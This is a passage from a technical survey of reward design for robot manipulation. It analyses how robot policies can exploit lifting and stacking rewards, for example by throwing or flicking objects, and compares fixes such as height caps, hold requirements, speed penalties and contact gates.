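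In the stacking arrangement that had led to 69 per cent wrong stacks, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong stacks disappeared. Redrawing the scene without moving anything back did not help, as those runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 episodes.

A simpler fix is to give no reward whenever an unnamed object moves. This failed on the drawer task because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. Training with that rule reduced successes in 512 episodes from 88 to 25.

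Re-rendering needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator with a saved record of the scene and a list of the objects named in the instruction. A designer who has these for a drawer can usually measure the drawer's position directly, so the method is probably most useful for tasks like folding cloth, where the objects are easy to name but success is hard to define. It cannot score video from a real robot unless the designer first reconstructs the scene, although policies trained with it in simulation can still run on real hardware.

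The repair also keeps the reward from measuring side effects. A policy that opens the right drawer but knocks over an unnamed cup gets the same score as one that leaves the cup alone. The repair would not have exposed the false grasp either, because the hand would still be in front of the object after the program had reset everything else.

### Withholding reward in doubtful cases

Another approach withholds reward when the images provide too little evidence of progress. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the robot's latest five frames with clips from one successful demonstration and uses the best match to estimate how far the task has progressed. The policy earns a reward only if the match is close enough and the estimate is higher than any earlier one in the episode.

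The threshold for a close match comes from comparing parts of the demonstration with one another. To show its effect, Yang and colleagues scored a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth. For every model, they gave an attempt one point each time its estimated progress reached a new maximum, then divided the failed attempt's total by the successful attempt's total.

| Reward model | Failure's reward as a share of success's |
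|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| RARM without the threshold | about 1.89 |

Without the threshold, the failed attempt earned almost twice as much as the successful one. This comparison uses only one pair of attempts, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it works. In a broader test, which involved training on nine simulated tasks with five runs each, RARM had the best overall results.

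Even with the threshold, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. Such failures could still become more common if most other attempts earned less, by the rule from the drawer experiments. The threshold mainly filters out scenes that do not resemble the demonstration, and an arm opening the neighbouring drawer may look very similar to the demonstration.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found similar weaknesses in rewards for programs that generate videos of robots. One video scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality despite physical defects, which something in the scene hid, much as the hand hid the missing grasp. Another scored 0.80 after the program had simplified the background. Two more showed physically impossible events and almost no useful movement, but their scores of 2.76 and 3.0 out of 5 were not high. The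 rewards also stayed within a narrow range during training. The examples therefore show that the scoring was unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that the programs learned to exploit it.

In Li and colleagues' alternative, a model first describes what is visible in a video without access to the instruction. This reduces the risk that it describes the expected outcome instead of what happened. The method then compares the description with a fixed list of the task's requirements and rechecks doubtful frames. A video receives no reward if the task has clearly failed or something essential is out of sight. This could have caught the false grasp, provided the model detected that the video did not show the fingers touching the object.

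Unless the model classifies the attempt as a failure and sets the reward to zero, the reward combines scores for the task, the physics and the picture quality. A robot that acts on the wrong object can get a task score of at most 0.2 out of 1, but with perfect physics and a clear picture its total can still reach 0.44. Acting on the wrong object would then earn more than doing nothing useful. Li and colleagues report fewer undeserved rewards in tests on recorded videos. But they had repeatedly revised the system using 180 sample videos, and they acknowledge that results on those samples do not show how well it would handle new ones.

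## Height caps, sustained holds and speed penalties

A designer can correct a single faulty term in a hand-written reward, but not in a learned reward model. Three corrections are common for discouraging throwing. A height cap stops the reward from increasing above a set height. A sustained-hold condition gives the reward only if the object stays up for a set number of steps. A speed penalty lowers the reward when movement is fast, or withholds it until the object slows down.

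We can test height caps, sustained holds and speed penalties on the throws calculated earlier. The object is thrown straight up from the table, with no air drag, and the program reads its position every 50 milliseconds. The intended behaviour is still to hold the object 0.2 m above the table for 5 seconds.

### Capping the reward for height

When the reward adds up height over time, a 6 m/s throw scores 1.50 metre-seconds and the hold scores 1.00. If the reward stops growing at 0.2 m, the same throw scores only 0.24 because it lasts just 1.22 seconds. To match the hold, the object would have to stay in the air for about 5 seconds, which takes a launch at 24.5 m/s and a ceiling more than 30 m high.

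The cap also removes two other ways of scoring higher than the hold. Lifting the object to 0.8 m no longer earns extra reward, and six throws in a row at 4 m/s now score 0.92, compared with 2.7 without a cap.

Caps take several forms. The lifting term in robosuite is either 0 or 1, so extra height earns nothing. *Catch It All!* (Shukla, Fay and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot to catch objects that people toss to it, using a clipped height reward that is 0 up to 0.2 m, rises linearly to 1 at 1.5 m, and stays at 1 above that. A designer can also use a function such as tanh, which levels off gradually.

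Other tasks have a target height. One level in *tasks phase 3*, a task description from the Max Planck campus in Tübingen, requires the robot to lift a cube to a fixed height of 8.25 cm. A natural reward for such a goal is the negative distance from the target height, −|*z* − *z*<sub>goal</sub>|, which penalizes lifting the cube too high as much as not lifting it high enough.

The table below shows the total reward from each form over 5 seconds, where *h* is the object's height above the tabletop in metres. The scales differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

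| Reward per second | Left on the table | 6 m/s throw | Held at 0.2 m | Held at 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*, no cap | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| *h*, capped at 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 whenever *h* is above 0.1 | 0 | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| tanh(*h* / 0.1) | 0 | 1.20 | 4.82 | 5.00 |
| Minus the distance from 0.2 m | −1.00 | −2.02 | 0 | −3.00 |

The hold scores higher than the throw under all four alternatives. With the target-height reward, a hard throw scores worse than leaving the object on the table. A gentle throw at 2 m/s scores −0.94, slightly better than doing nothing, because the object spends 0.4 seconds closer to its target.

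The cap has to be near the height the designer wants. The clipped term in *Catch It All!* covers a range of 1.3 m, which may suit catching. In the lifting example, though, a cap at 1.3 m would give the 6 m/s throw a score of 1.26, still higher than the score for the hold at 0.2 m.

A cap is weaker when the reward depends on the greatest height reached. A 2 m/s throw just reaches 0.2 m and earns as much as a lift to the same height. A cap has no effect if the episode ends with a bonus as soon as the object rises above a set height. The object thrown at 1.8 m/s in the 17 cm task would still earn that bonus, because the bonus requires no extra height.

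One way to discourage throwing is to let the episode continue after the robot meets the success condition. In the lifting example in Isaac Lab's *Environment Setup and Validation*, a training option switches off the success condition, so an episode ends only when the robot drops the object or 5 seconds have passed. A thrown object then comes down within the episode, and the policy loses the reward it would have earned by holding on.

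The same example shows that a fixed reward for lifting needs a threshold above the object's starting height. The cube starts at 5.5 cm, but anything above 4 cm counts as a lift. In a short test logged in the documentation, an untrained policy earned 0.105 for lifting, while its reward for reaching the cube was zero to four decimal places. This is probably because the cube counts as lifted until it falls 1.5 cm to the threshold, which takes about 0.06 seconds. The error is probably harmless here because every policy gets the same extra reward.

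### Requiring the object to stay up

A sustained-hold condition would exclude that brief reward, but not necessarily throws. Suppose the object must stay above 0.1 m for 10 consecutive steps, or half a second. An object thrown at 4 m/s stays above that height for 0.76 seconds, or 15 steps, so it meets the condition.

To stay above a line for *T* seconds, a thrown object must cross it at a speed of *gT*/2, because gravity needs half the time to stop it and half to bring it back. It also needs enough extra speed at launch to reach the line at height *h*. The slowest launch that passes is

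speed = √[(*gT*/2)² + 2*gh*]

For a line at 0.1 m, this gives the following speeds.

| Time required above 0.1 m | Launch speed needed | Peak height |
|---|---|---|
| A single moment | 1.4 m/s | 0.10 m |
| 0.5 seconds (10 steps) | 2.8 m/s | 0.41 m |
| 1 second (20 steps) | 5.1 m/s | 1.33 m |
| 2 seconds (40 steps) | 9.9 m/s | 5.01 m |

(Ten readings 50 milliseconds apart span only nine gaps, or 0.45 seconds. If the program counts readings, a throw at 2.6 m/s is enough for the 10-step condition.)

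The hold should be longer for arms that can throw faster. An object thrown by the arm considered earlier, whose hand moves at 1.6 m/s, stays above 0.1 m for at most 0.16 seconds, so a 10-step hold comfortably excludes such throws. A simulated arm without realistic speed limits may need a hold of 2 seconds or more.

Hold requirements vary widely between tasks. *Cyclops Reorient*, a log of reward experiments with a robot hand that turns objects, lists a hold of 5 steps. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Catch It! Learning to Catch in Flight with Mobile Dexterous Hands*, count a catch only if the hand is still holding the object when the 2.5-second episode ends.

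Longer holds make successes rarer early in training. If a partly trained policy has a 5 per cent chance of dropping the object at each step, it completes a 10-step hold 60 per cent of the time, a 20-step hold 36 per cent and a 40-step hold 13 per cent. A reward that arrives only at the end of the hold is therefore harder to learn from when the hold is longer.

The program also has to count how many steps the object has been up. If the policy's observations leave out this count, the first and last steps of a hold can have identical observations but different values. Adding the count to the observations solves this.

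### Requiring the object to be slow

A thrown object is slow only near the top of its flight. Gravity changes its speed by 9.81 m/s every second, so however hard it was thrown, it stays below 0.2 m/s for 2 × 0.2 / 9.81 = 0.041 seconds, which is less than one 50-millisecond step.

If the program checks speed at only one step, a throw can still pass. The object's vertical velocity is within 0.2 m/s of zero for 0.041 seconds. With random timing, a reading falls in that period about 82 per cent of the time, and a policy could learn to time the throw so that a reading always falls there. But the velocity changes by 0.49 m/s between readings, so two consecutive readings cannot both be within 0.2 m/s of zero. Requiring both height and low speed for two consecutive steps therefore excludes every free throw. Requiring a few more steps would guard against an object that the hand bats or slows near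 the top.

This takes far less time than a hold based on height alone, which must last a full second to exclude throws of up to 5.1 m/s. But like a test of height alone, it would still accept a cube resting on another cube.

In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) use a strict speed condition for a different reason. They trained a robot hand to turn an object to a chosen orientation, and at first counted any orientation close enough to the target as a success. In simulation the fingers steadied the object near the target, but on the real hand they often kept moving, so the object overshot and swung back and forth. Chen and colleagues blame differences between the simulator and reality, such as delays and sensor noise.

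They changed the definition of success so that the finger joints and the object must also be nearly still. The object must move slower than 0.04 m/s and rotate slower than 0.5 radians per second. A thrown object would stay below 0.04 m/s for only 0.008 seconds. Their policy acts 12 times a second, so a reading would fall within that window in about one throw in ten.

### Charging for speed

A designer can also subtract a speed penalty from the reward at every step. If the penalty is proportional to the object's speed, its total is proportional to the distance the object travels, so a slow lift and a fast one along the same path receive the same total penalty. Penalizing the square of the speed instead gives the fast lift a larger total penalty.

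Suppose the reward per second is the object's height minus *k* times its squared speed. Over a throw at speed *v*, the squared speed adds up to

(2/3) × *v*³ / *g*

The summed height is (2/3) × *v*³ / *g*², as calculated earlier, which is smaller by a factor of *g*. The throw's total score is therefore its summed height multiplied by 1 − *kg*. If *k* is greater than 1/*g*, or about 0.10, every throw scores below zero, whatever its speed.

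With *k* = 0.2, a 6 m/s throw scores −1.44 instead of 1.50. Raising the object to 0.2 m at a steady 0.2 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.2 × 0.04 × 1 second = 0.008, which hardly changes the score of the hold. The result for throws assumes that the object lands at the height it left and then stops. The penalty also cannot offset a large bonus. At 20 steps per second, it totals less than 1 point over the first 0.2 seconds of the 1.8 m/s throw, far less than a bonus of 100.

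Most published penalties apply to the robot, not the object. Zhang and colleagues penalise the size of the policy's commands. Shukla and colleagues penalise joint speed, acceleration, torque and several kinds of jerky movement. In robosuite, the wiping task penalises acceleration, but the lifting reward has no term for the commands.

A penalty on joint speed applies while the arm swings to throw an object, but not while the object is in flight. Shukla and colleagues multiply squared joint speed by one ten-thousandth. A joint 0.8 m from an object must turn at 7.5 radians per second to launch it at 6 m/s, which incurs a penalty of 0.0056 per step. Even after a twentyfold increase later in training, the penalty is 0.11 per step, while the three task rewards in *Catch It All!* can add up to 9. Other penalties would add to this, but the speed penalty alone is too small to rule out a throw that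 earns much more reward.

### Auditing SAPIEN's lifting task

SAPIEN's lifting tutorial provides a complete program for testing these repairs. The analysis below is of the program's code, and SAPIEN does not report that any policy exploited it.

The code measures height at the cube's centre, which has to rise from 2 cm to more than 4 cm above the table to earn the bonus of 100. Tipping the cube does not earn the bonus, because even when a 4 cm cube is balanced on one corner, its centre is only 3.46 cm above the table.

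A throw at the 0.63 m/s calculated earlier could trigger it. The arm's base is about 56 cm from the cube, and the policy can command each joint to turn at up to 1 radian per second. One shoulder joint could therefore move the hand upwards at about 0.56 m/s, and a second joint could add the remaining 0.07 m/s or so. This assumes the motors reach the commanded speeds.

The code checks the cube's height only once per action, after 20 simulation steps. If each step lasts 0.01 seconds, as the settings suggest, the checks are 0.2 seconds apart and would miss some throws. A throw at 0.8 m/s keeps the cube above the line for 0.10 seconds, so with random timing it triggers the bonus about half the time. From about 1.2 m/s, the cube stays above the line long enough for a check to detect it every time.

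Once the fingers hold the cube, the policy has little reason to prefer such a throw to a lift. A hand rising at 0.2 m/s lifts the cube by 2 cm in a tenth of a second, so throwing saves almost no time. But the policy could also throw the cube without grasping it. Flicking or scooping it upwards with a finger earns the same 100 points as gripping and lifting it, and the policy might learn to flick the cube before it learns to grip it.

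The three repairs have different effects here:

- **A cap on the height reward** changes only the final step. At present a cube that is 20 cm up at the last check earns 10 points for height in addition to the 100. A cap would remove most of those 10 points but leave the bonus.
- **A hold of five checks** spans 0.8 seconds. A throw would need a speed of 4.0 m/s to pass, far beyond what this arm's commands seem to allow.
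- **A speed limit of 0.2 m/s at two checks in a row** excludes throws of any speed, because the cube's speed changes by almost 2 m/s between checks.

None of these repairs affects the policy that stalls at 1.9 cm, which earns its reward without reaching the line. The success rule in DexSuite's lifting task sets no minimum time or maximum speed.

### What penalties cost

A speed penalty lowers the reward for useful movement as well as for throwing. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with an energy penalty, the sum of each joint's speed times its torque. The policy learned fastest without the penalty and more slowly as the penalty's weight increased, and learning began to fail when the weight became too large. They trained on a single object and without the usual random changes to the simulated physics, so the result shows the direction of the effect but doesn't give a weight that other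 designers can copy.

A penalty that has little effect on a skilled policy may stop an unskilled one from learning. Suppose each attempt at a lift incurs 5 points in penalties, and a successful lift is rewarded with 50. Attempting the lift then raises the average score only if it succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time, so a policy that succeeds less often scores higher by keeping still.

Some penalties make the task easier to learn. Chen and colleagues wanted their robot hand to turn objects in the air, but the policy tended to use the table for support. They added a penalty for contact between the object and the table. Policies trained with it succeeded in the air 87 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent without it. Unlike the energy penalty, this one applied to a behaviour the designers did not want at all.

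### Raising penalties during training

A penalty curriculum starts with small penalties and increases them once the policy has learned something. In the example above, dividing the penalty by 20 reduces the penalty for an attempt to 0.25 points, so attempts are worthwhile at a success rate of 0.5 per cent. The designer can restore the full penalty when the policy succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time.

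Shukla and colleagues increase their penalties on the arm and hand from 1 to 20 times the original weight as training progresses. They also gradually change the simulator's limits on torque, the turning force at each joint. Some joints of their robot tolerate only 5 newton-metres. If a simulator cuts off any torque above the limit, the policy can command too much without consequences, but the real robot has no such cutoff. The simulator therefore starts with the normal limits and gradually raises them to twice their value, while the reward continues to penalise any torque above the normal limits.

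The torque schedule was tested in the training simulator and in a second simulator with different physics. The policies in this test received the object's exact position.

| Policy | Underhand, training simulator | Overhand, training simulator | Underhand, second simulator | Overhand, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the torque schedule | 79.5% | 60.0% | 81.6% | 22.1% |
| Without it | 75.2% | 51.4% | 43.8% | 8.8% |

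The schedule made a modest difference in the training simulator but a large one in the second simulator. It also reduced the mechanical power the joints used. But both policies trained with the rising penalties, so the comparison does not show how much the penalties contributed.

Penalties can also increase all at once. A function in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.curriculums* replaces a reward's weight with a new one once training passes a chosen number of steps. Designers who want a gradual increase can write their own rule and apply it through a more general function in the same file.

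A sudden increase in the penalty is risky if the policy is still unreliable. If the penalty for an attempt rises from 0.005 points to 5, the success rate needed to make an attempt worthwhile rises from 0.01 to 10 per cent. A policy that succeeds 5 per cent of the time gains points on average by trying before the change but loses points afterwards, so further training teaches it to stop trying.

This may have happened to the user who posted *Lift Task Kinova Drifting Away from Task*. The user was training a Kinova arm in Isaac Lab to grasp and lift a cube. The arm at first approached the cube, but around the 500th round of training it began to retract from it. The gripper also moved less as training went on and stayed open most of the time.

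The timing fits the increase in motion penalties, which rise a thousandfold after 10,000 steps in the two lifting tasks described earlier. Isaac Lab's log for its own lifting example shows 1,536 steps per round across 64 simulated robots, or 24 steps per robot. At that rate, the increase would come at about round 417, shortly before the user noticed the change.

The post does not give the penalty settings, so this remains a guess. Penalties on movement would also more easily explain why an arm stops than why it retreats, unless weak commands return it to a resting position. The user had also changed the joints' stiffness, damping and speed limits, any of which could have contributed. A simple test would be to train once with the penalties held at their starting weights. If the arm still drifted away, the change in penalty weights could not be the cause.

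### Paying for time held

A designer who wants a stable hold can reward it directly. Zhang and colleagues do this in *Catch It!*, where a wheeled robot with an arm and a hand catches thrown objects. At each step, the robot receives a "stability reward" proportional to how long it has held the object so far.

The total reward for a hold grows roughly with the square of its duration. The policy acts 25 times a second, so before any weighting, a 0.2-second touch earns 0.6 points, a 1-second hold earns 13 and a 2-second hold earns 51. The reward therefore strongly favours long holds, but it gives a policy early in training very little for the brief touches that come before a catch.

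Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by training in two stages. The robot first learned to reach the object, with a reward for touching it, and then trained with the stability reward. In simulation it caught between 65 and 84 per cent of throws, depending on the type of object, none of which it had seen in training. A robot that skipped the first stage caught 6 to 22 per cent.

Shukla and colleagues later tested the same kind of stability reward against four alternatives. Every version kept the clipped height reward, the penalties, and a reward with a weight of 4 for nearness between the object and the palm. Each version also added one reward from the table below, usually also with a weight of 4. The second column gives the combined weight of all distance-based rewards.

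| Added reward | Weight on distance | Underhand, training simulator | Overhand, training simulator | Underhand, second simulator | Overhand, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from fingertips to object | 8 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 81.6% | 22.1% |
| More weight on palm distance | 8 | 73.8% | 58.5% | 16.2% | 8.2% |
| Fingertip distance and contact, half weight each | 6 | 33.1% | 31.1% | 15.3% | 1.1% |
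| Time held | 4 | 17.1% | 31.2% | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Contact with fingers and palm | 4 | 9.0% | 22.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

In the training simulator, rewarding time held did much worse than increasing the reward for nearness to the palm, with underhand success rates of 17.1 and 73.8 per cent respectively. In the second simulator, this stability reward came second overall, but its lead over palm distance could be chance because the confidence intervals overlap. Its underhand success rate was almost the same in both simulators, whereas the rate for palm distance fell by more than three quarters, probably because the palm-distance policy had learned to rely on details of the first simulator's physics.

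The best policy was trained with a reward that increases as the fingertip farthest from the object's surface moves closer to it. This encourages a full grip and gives the policy feedback before any finger touches the object. After further training to work from noisy camera estimates, it caught 38.9 per cent of 36 underhand tosses and 36.1 per cent of 36 overhand tosses on the real robot.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding time held. In the training simulator, success largely tracks the weight on the distance reward. The two versions with a weight of 8 did best, and the two with a weight of 4 had the lowest underhand success. The penalties grew twentyfold in every version, so the versions with a lower distance weight also had less reward to offset them. Shukla and colleagues also did not use Zhang's two-stage training. A fairer test would keep the distance weight at 8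 and add the stability reward only after the robot had learned to reach the object.

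## Paying for height only while the object is held

Height caps, sustained holds and speed penalties are meant to make a throw worth less than a lift. A contact gate instead rewards height only while the hand is holding or touching the object. Suppose a hand throws an object upwards at 6 m/s and releases it 10 cm above the table. Without a gate, the throw scores more than 1.5 metre-seconds of height, compared with 1.0 for the intended 5-second hold. With a gate, only the 0.03 seconds before release count, and the throw scores about 0.001.

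The success bonus must also depend on the arm holding the object. In SAPIEN's lifting task, if only the height term had this condition, the arm could still earn the 100-point bonus by flicking the cube upwards.

### Adding and multiplying rewards

Most lifting rewards add separate scores together. The table below compares adding two scores with multiplying them. One score measures how near the hand is to the object, and the other measures the object's height. Both range from 0 to 1.

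| Situation | Nearness | Height | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand beside an object on the table | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Object in the air, hand far away | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Object resting on the back of the hand | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Object gripped and raised | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the reward adds the height and nearness scores, a policy can collect one in full and ignore the other. Multiplying them makes the whole reward zero when either score is zero, so hovering and throwing earn nothing. *Scoop-and-Toss* uses this kind of reward. A gate is a product in which one factor is always 0 or 1. Both methods can still reward the case in the third row, where the object lies on the back of the hand, near it and high up but not gripped.

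*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) directly compares adding rewards with multiplying them, but in language models rather than robots. Its goal is to shorten the models' answers without making the answers worse. When the researchers added a reward for brevity to the reward for good answers, the models quickly shortened their answers and performed much worse, whatever weight brevity had. Multiplying the two rewards avoided this collapse. The same arithmetic applies to rewards for nearness and height, although the experiment did not test how easily a robot would learn from their product.

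Multiplying the height and nearness scores can make learning harder. While the object lies on the table, its height score is 0, so moving the hand closer doesn't increase the reward. Designers therefore usually keep a separate reward for approaching the object and multiply only the height term.

Negative factors cause another problem. If a task score is multiplied by a penalty of −0.5 for rough movement, improving the score from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the reward from −0.1 to −0.4, so the robot is rewarded for doing the task worse. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) avoids this by requiring every term to be positive or zero, and turns penalties into positive scores that shrink as movement gets rougher. Its reward multiplies a score for the position of the robot's base by one for the pose of its gripper. The base score stops rising once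 the robot is near the target, and after that only the gripper score can improve. The robot therefore learns to travel to the target before reaching for it, without an explicit gate.

### Gates based on position and contact

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, use a strict gate based on position. A simulated arm has to lift a cube with 5 cm edges, and at each step it earns

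reward = 50 × (*h* − 0.01)

where *h* is the cube's height in metres. The arm receives this only when the centre of its gripper is less than 1 cm from the centre of the cube. At a height of 20 cm it earns 9.5 per step, and the formula has no upper limit.

Every face of the cube is 2.5 cm from its centre, so the midpoint between the fingers has to be well inside the cube. This is possible only with a finger on either side, so a cube balanced on top of closed fingers would not qualify.

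For a different robot and a 6 cm box, the reward is 500 × (*h* − 0.012) while "both grippers" touch the box and it is at least 1.2 cm above the table. "Both grippers" probably means the two fingers of one hand, because the policy sends only eight commands. This condition is looser, since a box resting on top of both fingers would meet it.

*Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) rewards height only when the thumb and at least one other finger are touching the object. This reward rises steadily over the first 2 cm of lift and is then capped. Above 2 cm, the policy is rewarded for bringing the object to its target position and orientation.

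Some gates that designers describe as contact tests measure distance. In *TeamHOI* (2026), simulated human figures lift a table together, and a hand counts as in contact when it is within 4 cm of a contact point. A separate reward starts when the hands come within 6 cm and depends on the farther hand, so a figure cannot make up for one badly placed hand with the other.

### Five stages of stacking

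Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, trained robot arms to stack objects of many shapes, including slanted blocks and a bar 15 cm long. Their training reward, used only in simulation, divides the task into five stages. Each stage has a score from 0 to 1, and the highest stage that scores above 0.1 is active. The reward is the sum of the active stage's score and 1 for each stage below it, divided by 5.

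| Stage | What raises the score | Reward per step | Exploit it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp | Gripper near the top object, then fingers closing | up to 0.20 | Hovering with open fingers, which earns about 0.10 |
| Lift | Object's centre rising from 5.5 to 10 cm, multiplied by a score for closing the fingers | 0.22 to 0.40 | Flipping a small brick, lifting ever higher, throwing with an open hand |
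| Hover | Object near a point 4 cm above the centre of the bottom object | 0.42 to 0.60 | Holding the object up in the wrong place |
| Stack | Object within 3 cm sideways and 1 cm vertically of that point | 0.80 | Waiting just short of a stack |
| Leave | Object still stacked, gripper moving to 10 cm above it | 0.82 to 1.00 | Holding the object in place without letting go |

The reward in the lift stage depends only partly on whether the gripper is holding the object. The finger score is 1 when a sensor detects a grasp, but fully closed fingers score 0.5 even if they hold nothing. If the arm batted an object above 10 cm with a closed gripper, it would receive 0.30 per step while the object stayed there, compared with 0.40 for a proper lift.

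Standing the 15 cm bar on end could also trigger the lift stage, repeating the flipped-brick problem. The reward measures height from the bar's centre, which would then be 7.5 cm up, above the 5.5 cm minimum. With its fingers closed but not gripping the bar, the arm would earn about 0.24 per step, more than the 0.20 for gripping the bar where it lies.

The hover stage has no gate, and its score stays above 0.1 up to about 17 cm from the target point. The arm would therefore earn 0.46 per step if two objects were side by side with their centres 10 cm apart, which is more than it would earn for a full lift elsewhere in the basket. Pushing them to within 5 cm of each other would raise that to 0.53. Lee and colleagues plot an example episode that begins in the grasp stage, so either the objects started far apart or the program had a condition missing from the formulas.

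These weaknesses are inferred from the published formulas and have not been reported as behaviour. At most they would create local optima, because completing the stack earns more. Over a 400-step episode, leaving the objects side by side at 0.53 per step earns about 210, while an arm that earns 0.46 per step for 150 steps and then completes the stack earns about 320.

The usual condition requires the robot to be holding the object, but the success test in simulation requires the robot to have let go. The top object must touch the bottom one and must not touch the robot or the basket. On the real robot, the program cannot detect contact between objects, so the gripper must be fully open. Lee and colleagues also count only stacks standing at the end of the episode, which excludes objects that pass through the right position and fall off.

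### Gating success but not the reward

In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) include the grasp condition in the success test but not in the training reward. Their four-fingered robot hand picks up a small block with some of its fingers, then uses the others for a second task, such as pressing a button or pulling a drawer. The lift counts as a success only if the block is off the table and within 3 cm of its goal, and all the grasping fingers are within 7 cm of the block's centre.

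The training reward is a weighted sum in which bringing the block to its goal earns up to 40 per step and having the palm and fingers near the block earns at most 12. A policy could in principle earn most of the reward without a grasp, but the nine grasping policies succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time on average. This is probably because the reward depends on distance from a fixed goal in the air, and the hand has no easier way to keep a block there than to hold it.

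In real-robot tests, the hand completed the second task in 61 of 75 trials, but in 27 of those it had dropped the block. Only the other 34 met the full definition of success, which includes the grasp condition. Without that condition, the success rate would have been 81 per cent instead of 45 per cent.

*HDMI* (2025) reports a similar effect for humanoid robots that learn from videos of people. The researchers trained one version with a reward for touching objects in the right places and another without it. Both appeared about equally successful at pushing a box until the researchers began ending attempts when the robot made contact in the wrong place. The version trained without the contact reward then succeeded far less often. It had often pressed against the side of the box instead of its edge, which made the push unstable.

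### Contact without a grasp

How well a gate works depends on how accurately it tests whether the object is held. The next table applies three of the tests above to a 5 cm cube that is not touching the tabletop.

| Situation | Gripper centre within 1 cm of cube's centre | Thumb and another finger touching | Fingers within 7 cm of cube's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripped between the fingers | passes | passes | passes |
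| Balanced on top of the fingers | fails | passes | passes |
| Pinned against a wall by the fingertips | fails | passes | passes |
| Wedged in a gap, with the hand nearby | fails | fails | passes |
| In the air, 20 cm from the hand | fails | fails | fails |

These ways of faking a hold are inferred from the conditions rather than from observing trained policies. All three tests rule out throwing the object, but only the strict position test rules out everything except gripping it.

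Pinning is physically plausible because the wall pushes back on the object as a second finger would. To slide a cube up a wall, the fingertips must overcome its weight and the friction from the wall. A 100-gram cube weighs about 1 newton. If the friction coefficient is 1.0 at the fingertips and 0.5 at the wall, a push of 2 newtons is enough. If the two coefficients are equal, no push is hard enough. A designer can rule out pinning and wedging by requiring the raised object to touch nothing but the hand.

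A cube balanced on an open palm is harder to classify. Foong and colleagues deliberately allow the palm to help hold the block, and carrying an object this way is acceptable for some tasks. A designer who wants a firm grip can move or tilt the hand during the episode, which would make a balanced cube fall off.

Contact readings can also be wrong. Frizza's simulated fingers sank into the cube, and a gate based on contact would have counted that as a touch. *DexRepNet++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by measuring how deeply the simulated hand overlaps the object or table. If the overlap is too deep, the policy earns no bonus for bringing the object to its target. The lifting reward has no contact gate, so the policy earns 1 point per step whenever the object is more than 2 cm above the table. Training begins with human demonstrations of grasping, which probably makes throwing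 less likely because the policy has already learned to pick objects up.

Real sensors sometimes miss a contact. If a sensor misses 10 per cent of readings at random, a policy that must register contact for 20 consecutive steps passes only 12 per cent of the time, even with a perfect grip. *PGX* (2026), a system that decides when a humanoid robot should move to the next stage of a task, counts a grasp only if the hand is in the correct state, the object is close to the wrist and the object has risen above its resting height. An empty closed hand does not meet these conditions, which must also hold for a minimum time so that a single faulty reading does not count.

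### When the gate rarely opens

A strict gate can make rewards too rare to learn from, which is the problem shaping was supposed to solve. Under Dai and colleagues' position gate, the arm gets no reward until the gripper surrounds the object and lifts it more than 1 cm. With a standard training algorithm, the reward stayed close to zero on all three objects they tested with that arm, in ten training runs per object.

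The researchers added a reward for affecting the object in predictable ways, a quantity called empowerment. Pushing or lifting a box has more predictable results than knocking it off a table. Early in training, they also rewarded surprising movements of the object, which led the robot to make contact with it. With these additions, the robot earned lifting rewards faster than with two other exploration methods. But the original reward also had no term for approaching the object, so the experiment does not show how much of the difficulty came from rewarding height only while the object was held.

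*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) finds the same weakness in lifting rewards written by Claude, a language model. Many of them guide the robot to approach the object and open its fingers, but reward height only after a yes-or-no test detects a grasp. The paper classes this as a failure because the main feedback about moving the object depends on "a brittle grasp proxy".

A partial gate is a compromise that reduces the height reward, rather than removing it, when the robot isn't holding the object. At 20 per cent of the normal reward, a 6 m/s throw scores 0.30 metre-seconds instead of 1.50, while the 5-second hold still scores 1.00. An accidental nudge that raises the object still gives the algorithm some feedback. The hold outscores this throw at any share below two thirds of the normal reward, but the share must be smaller for faster throws.

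### Losing reward between stages

Reward can also drop between stages, as it did in the gap between the grasp and stack rewards that left the Lego arm holding its brick. The five-stage reward avoids that gap because each stage gives a higher reward than the one before and the hover stage doesn't require a grasp. The arm can lower the object towards the stack without losing the reward for having lifted it.

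Letting go is still a risk. An arm that holds the object in its stacked position earns 0.80 per step. If it releases the object, it earns up to 1.00 when the stack stands and about 0.53 when the object falls beside the bottom one. Assuming the arm does not try again after a fall, letting go earns more on average only if the stack stands more than 57 per cent of the time. A stricter hover stage, which rewarded the arm only while it held the object, might leave it with 0.10 after a fall and raise the break-even rate to 78 per cent. This calculation is also an inference, but it shows that a stricter condition for reward in one stage can discourage the arm from attempting the next.

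Moving to the next stage too early causes the opposite failure. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned reward that estimates the current stage and the progress within it. When the researchers removed the part that identifies stages, the reward moved to the next stage before the arm had securely grasped the object. The arm often travelled to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

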